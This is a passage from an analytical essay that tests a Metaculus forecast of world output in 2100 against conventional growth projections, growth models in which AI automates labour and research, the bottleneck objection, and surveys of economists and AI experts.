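The conventional figures may also be too optimistic. Kenny and Gehan (2023) note in *Scenarios for Future Global Growth to 2050* that the International Monetary Fund's five-year forecasts tend to overpredict growth, and cite a study in which ten-year forecasts made in 2006 were much too high.

In 1992, the oil company Shell published two scenarios for the world economy. In the gloomier one, income per person in the OECD countries doubled between 1990 and 2020. It actually rose by 45%. Outside the OECD, income per person grew faster than in this scenario, rising 130% from 1995 to 2020, so Shell's error was mainly about the rich countries, which are at the technological frontier.

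Crespo Cuaresma and Zellmann's new projections are also less optimistic, on average, than their old ones in all five SSPs, with less progress in education, smaller productivity gains and slower catch-up by poor countries. The SSP figures also leave out the effect of climate change on growth, as Kenny and Gehan point out, while the OECD baseline includes it.

If the OECD baseline overstated annual growth by half a percentage point, output in 2100 would be about $240 trillion instead of $345 trillion. This would hardly change the comparison with $396,000 trillion, because both figures are less than a thousandth of that amount.

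In the OECD baseline, growth in world GDP per person slows to about 1¼% a year by 2050. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) estimates that it was 2.07% a year between 1950 and 2024. If that historical rate continued, income per person would be 5.2 times as high in 2100 as in 2020.

Conventional projections also have a deliberate bias in the other direction. Liu and McKibbin write that baselines are conservative about major technological breakthroughs, which they think are likely but too uncertain to include. In their survey, they find general agreement that growth in income per person will keep slowing, though they say AI could offset the slowdown in advanced economies.

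Leaving breakthroughs out of a projection matters less if future ones resemble those of the past. Liu and McKibbin note that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, perhaps because a new general-purpose technology arrived every few decades. A trend estimated from that record already includes the effects of electricity and computers. It would be badly wrong only if AI affected growth differently from those technologies.

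## Could AI make the economy grow as much as the 2100 forecast implies?

AI would differ from electricity and computers if it could fully replace workers, because the economy could then produce its own labour. In many growth models this makes growth accelerate, and the world could reach the Metaculus median for 2100 decades early. But a median that high implies at least about a 50% chance of very fast growth, and most other forecasters think the chance is much lower.

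### Why growth could accelerate

In 2021 Open Philanthropy published Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, which defines explosive growth as gross world product growing by more than 30% a year. Davidson starts with the history of world growth, which took about 6,000 years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few centuries to rise from there to 3%. One explanation is a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, the ideas raise output, and the extra output feeds more people.

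Davidson analyses several models of this loop. One is a simplified version of Roodman's, with these equations for output and ideas:

Y = A × K^α × L^β × W^(1−α−β)

Ȧ = s × A^φ × Y − δ × A

Y is output, A technology, K capital, L labour and W a fixed amount of land. Ȧ is the yearly change in technology, s the share of output that goes into research, and δ the rate at which technology decays. A lower φ means that new ideas get harder to find more quickly. Reinvested output also increases capital and labour, so more output means more of everything except land. If α + β is 0.9, doubling technology, capital and labour together raises output 3.7-fold.

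Growth accelerates if these increasing returns outweigh the growing difficulty of research:

α + β > −φ / (1 − φ)

Davidson takes φ = −3 as a cautious estimate, based on American data. At that value, a 1% improvement in technology makes further progress about 4% slower for a given amount of research. Once capital and labour have adjusted, the same improvement raises output, and with it research spending, by about 10%. This more than offsets the slowdown, so growth speeds up. But if labour doesn't respond to output, only capital adjusts. With α at 0.4, output then rises by just 1.7%, too little to offset the 4% slowdown.

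In Davidson's account, the loop broke around 1880, when people in rich countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. AI that could do any worker's job would restore the loop, because firms could turn output into more labour by building more AI systems.

The historical evidence for the loop is mixed. Davidson cites a study of five regions that were cut off from one another 10,000 years ago, in which the regions with larger populations had better technology by 1500. But data on output before 1500 are very poor, and most papers on long-run growth emphasise a single transition around the industrial revolution.

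Davidson gives two probabilities for explosive growth this century. The main text has "> 10%". An appendix has about 30%, for a period of more than ten years that begins before 2100 and in which output per person grows by over 30% a year. The higher figure rests on three estimates:

- a 45% chance that by 2080 AI can do any job that a top-quality person could do remotely
- an 80% chance that such AI would tend to cause explosive growth
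- a 75% chance that no unforeseen bottleneck would prevent it.

Multiplying these probabilities gives 27%, and Davidson adds a little for the chance of explosive growth without AI. He did very little research on the bottleneck estimate, and writes that his total might have been 15% or 60% on another day.

### How much automation is enough?

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews the models in a common framework. Their growth predictions depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is below 1 for machines and workers, a shortage of workers limits output however many machines there are, but if it is above 1, enough machines can make up for any shortage.

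For research, the key number is r, the growth in technology that each 1% of growth in research effort sustains in the long run. The table sorts the main cases by their effect on growth. The two cases of partial automation follow Davidson's account of a model that Trammell and Korinek also use.

| What AI automates | Further assumption | Effect on growth |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of tasks | The other tasks are essential | One-time gain |
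| A constant share of the remaining tasks each year | Workers move to the tasks that are left | Higher constant rate |
| Research only | r is below 1 and population grows | Temporary burst, then a slightly higher constant rate |
| Research only | r is above 1 | Ever faster |
| All production | Natural resources keep a fixed share of income | Much higher constant rate |
| All production | Resources don't limit output and machines keep improving | Ever faster |
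| Production and research | r is above the resource share of income | Ever faster, until resources run short |

When AI automates only research, better technology raises output, which pays for more machine researchers, and these improve technology again. The effect depends on r, the size of each further advance relative to the one before. If r is 1/3, as one estimate for the American economy suggests, a 1% advance leads to a further 0.33%, then 0.11%, and the effect dies out. If r is above 1, each advance is larger than the last. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that r is above 1 for AI software and may be about 5 for semiconductors. They also warn that research may need information from real economic activity, which extra computing can't supply.

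Even a temporary burst could matter, because the extra virtual researchers could work on automating everything else. With software as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The total computing capacity of Nvidia chips has been doubling about every ten months.

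Natural resources now receive less than 5% of income. If that share stayed at 5% while machines took over all production, economic growth would eventually rise from 2% a year to about 27%. Reaching the Metaculus median of $396,000 trillion in 2100 would take only constant growth of 14% a year from 2040, if output followed the OECD baseline until then.

Resources could still become a tighter constraint. Trammell and Korinek note that humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. The 2100 median is about 3,900 times the output of 2025, so at today's energy use per dollar, producing that much would take energy equal to up to 78% of that sunlight. People would have to use far less energy per dollar of output or find energy elsewhere.

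### The bottleneck objection

The main economic objection is that a few tasks may resist automation and hold back everything else. Suppose that an economy consists of many equally important tasks, that AI makes 90% of them free, and that output of the other 10% doesn't change. With an elasticity of substitution σ between tasks, total output rises by a factor of

0.1^(σ/(σ−1))

If σ is 0.5, the factor is 10. Multiplying the OECD baseline of about $345 trillion in 2100 by 10 gives $3,450 trillion. Growth from automation stops at that level, which is about a hundredth of the Metaculus median.

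This calculation assumes that workers from the automated tasks stay idle. If workers had been spread evenly over all tasks and the displaced ones moved to the remaining 10%, each of those tasks would have ten times as many workers, and output would rise 100-fold.

| Share of tasks that become free | σ | Gain if the other tasks don't change | Gain if all workers move to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5 | 10-fold | 100-fold |
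| 90% | 0.2 | 1.8-fold | 18-fold |
| 99% | 0.5 | 100-fold | 10,000-fold |
| 99% | 0.2 | 3.2-fold | 316-fold |

Gross world product would have to be about 1,150 times the OECD baseline to reach the Metaculus median. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5 and workers can move freely between tasks, automating 97% of tasks would be enough. The objection that unautomated tasks would hold back growth is therefore strong at 90% automation but very weak at 99%. However, retraining everyone for the few remaining jobs would be hard, and automated tasks wouldn't be free, because they would still need chips and energy.

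Much of the recent disagreement is therefore about how quickly the last tasks will be automated. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Tonetti fit a model of this kind to American data and simulate the automation of both production and research. In an earlier draft, the acceleration in growth raises output by only 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060. According to Princeton's summary (2026) of their February talk, AI may still deliver explosive growth, but with a 75-year delay. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that growth will accelerate only after the vast majority of these weak links are eliminated.

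Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disputes Jones's pace of automation. According to the post, Jones estimates from a century of data that about 2% of the remaining tasks are automated each year, and uses a σ of 0.2. Cutting the remaining tasks from 10% to 3% of the total would take about 60 years at that rate, compared with five or six years at 20% a year. The blogger expects automation to come earlier than Jones allows for and to raise growth to at least 30%. The only long record available covers machines that each did a narrow job, so it may be a poor guide to AI that can learn most jobs.

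According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a formal model by Davidson and colleagues allows runaway growth despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) calls the conditions for explosive growth in Davidson's work "demanding".

Other objections concern regulation, the supply of materials, and experiments that take a fixed amount of time. Davidson replies that the rewards for removing such obstacles would be huge and that a single country could be enough to start the process. Another objection is that people would still pay for some human work, such as care, that machines could do. But growth could be explosive for a while before such work absorbed most spending. These replies show that explosive growth is possible, but not that it is likely.

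Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews the arguments on both sides. According to the summary in Karger, Kuusela and colleagues' *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the review gives roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI is developed that can broadly substitute for human labour. It cites regulation, physical limits and the difficulty of making AI do what people intend as reasons for wide uncertainty.

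Economic statistics don't yet show an acceleration. The economist William Nordhaus proposed seven tests for one, using measures such as productivity, wages and the share of income that goes to capital. With data to 2014, five tests gave evidence against explosive growth, and the other two suggested it might arrive around 2100. Trammell and Korinek report that updating the analysis to 2025 doesn't change its conclusions. They add that if automated research sets off the acceleration, there may be little sign of it in the statistics beforehand.

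### How likely would explosive growth have to be?

Baseline growth would bring world output to about $150 trillion in 2040. If it then grew by 30% a year, it would pass $396,000 trillion around 2070. Output could still reach that level by 2100 if 30% growth began as late as 2071, but that growth would have to last almost thirty years. Ten years of 30% growth from 2040 would bring output to only about $2,100 trillion.

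A simple mixture of two possible futures shows how this affects the median. In one, growth averages the OECD baseline rate, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus found that spread among experts. In the other, growth jumps to 30% a year and stays there until 2100, with the jump equally likely in any year from 2030 to 2080.

| Probability of the 30% future | Median output in 2100, trillions of 2020 dollars |
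|---|---|
| 10% | 390 |
| 30% | 550 |
| 45% | 1,040 |
| 55% | 156,000 |
| 61% | 396,000 |

With a 30% chance of explosive growth, the median stays close to the baseline because more than half of the probability is still on ordinary growth. The median jumps once the chance passes 50%, and changing the assumed dates alters the exact figures but not this pattern. Ordinary growth almost never reaches $396,000 trillion, so a median that high requires at least a 50% chance of very fast growth, and more if some of that growth might come too late to reach that level by 2100.

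Davidson's 30% therefore doesn't support the Metaculus median. But the 45% chance he gave to AI being able to do remote work by 2080 now looks low. Trammell and Korinek report that by 2025 the median Metaculus forecast for human-level AI was 2033. If Davidson's 45% became 90% and his other estimates stayed the same, the chance of explosive growth would be 54%, which puts the median of the mixture above $100,000 trillion. So someone who shares his view of the economics could arrive at roughly the Metaculus figure just by being more confident that such AI will exist by 2080.

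### What other forecasters expect

In October 2025, 174 Metaculus forecasters gave a 58% chance that, if human-level AI arrived, world output would grow by at least 30% in one of the following 15 years. This barely supports the 2100 median, because the forecast is conditional on the AI arriving and covers only a single year of fast growth, while the median would require decades of it.

Forecasts for the first years after human-level AI are harder to reconcile. In March 2025, 63 forecasters on Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* (2021) expected the first year of 25% growth to come about four years after AGI, with quartiles of two years before and 15 years after. But in February 2025, 15 forecasters on Metaculus gave a median of only $28,300 for world GDP per person five years after AGI, with quartiles of $20,300 and $52,700. They gave a 4.1% chance that it would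 exceed $100,000.

The title of that question doesn't give a unit, so the $28,300 could be measured at purchasing power parity or at market exchange rates. It would be 9% above the 2025 average at purchasing power parity, which is too little to include a year of 25% growth, but 95% above it at market exchange rates, which is enough. Only 15 forecasters contributed, so the figure deserves little weight either way.

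Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They asked about economic growth in the United States, both overall and in a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The table gives forecasts of average yearly growth in 2045–2049 in the rapid scenario. The range runs from the median respondent's 10th percentile to the median respondent's 90th.

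| Group | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| General public | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, and their overall forecast for the same years was 2.5% annual growth. If the whole world grew at the AI experts' rate of 5.3% a year from 2030 to 2100, output would reach about $4,300 trillion, around a ninetieth of the Metaculus median.

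Some forecasts were much higher than the medians. When Karger and colleagues pooled the AI experts' distributions for the rapid scenario, the 90th percentile was 10% growth, the highest value their method allowed, and some experts had forecast growth well above that. The survey also stops at 2050, so a respondent who expected 4% growth in the 2040s could still expect explosive growth later.

Still, the scenario assumes AI with nearly all the capabilities that Davidson's argument requires, and the typical respondent expects growth like that of the United States after the Second World War. The economists' most common reason for not expecting faster growth was slow and uneven adoption, as with electricity and personal computers. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Karger and colleagues find that differing views on the economic effects of highly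 capable AI explain more of the experts' disagreement about long-run growth than differing views on how soon it will arrive.
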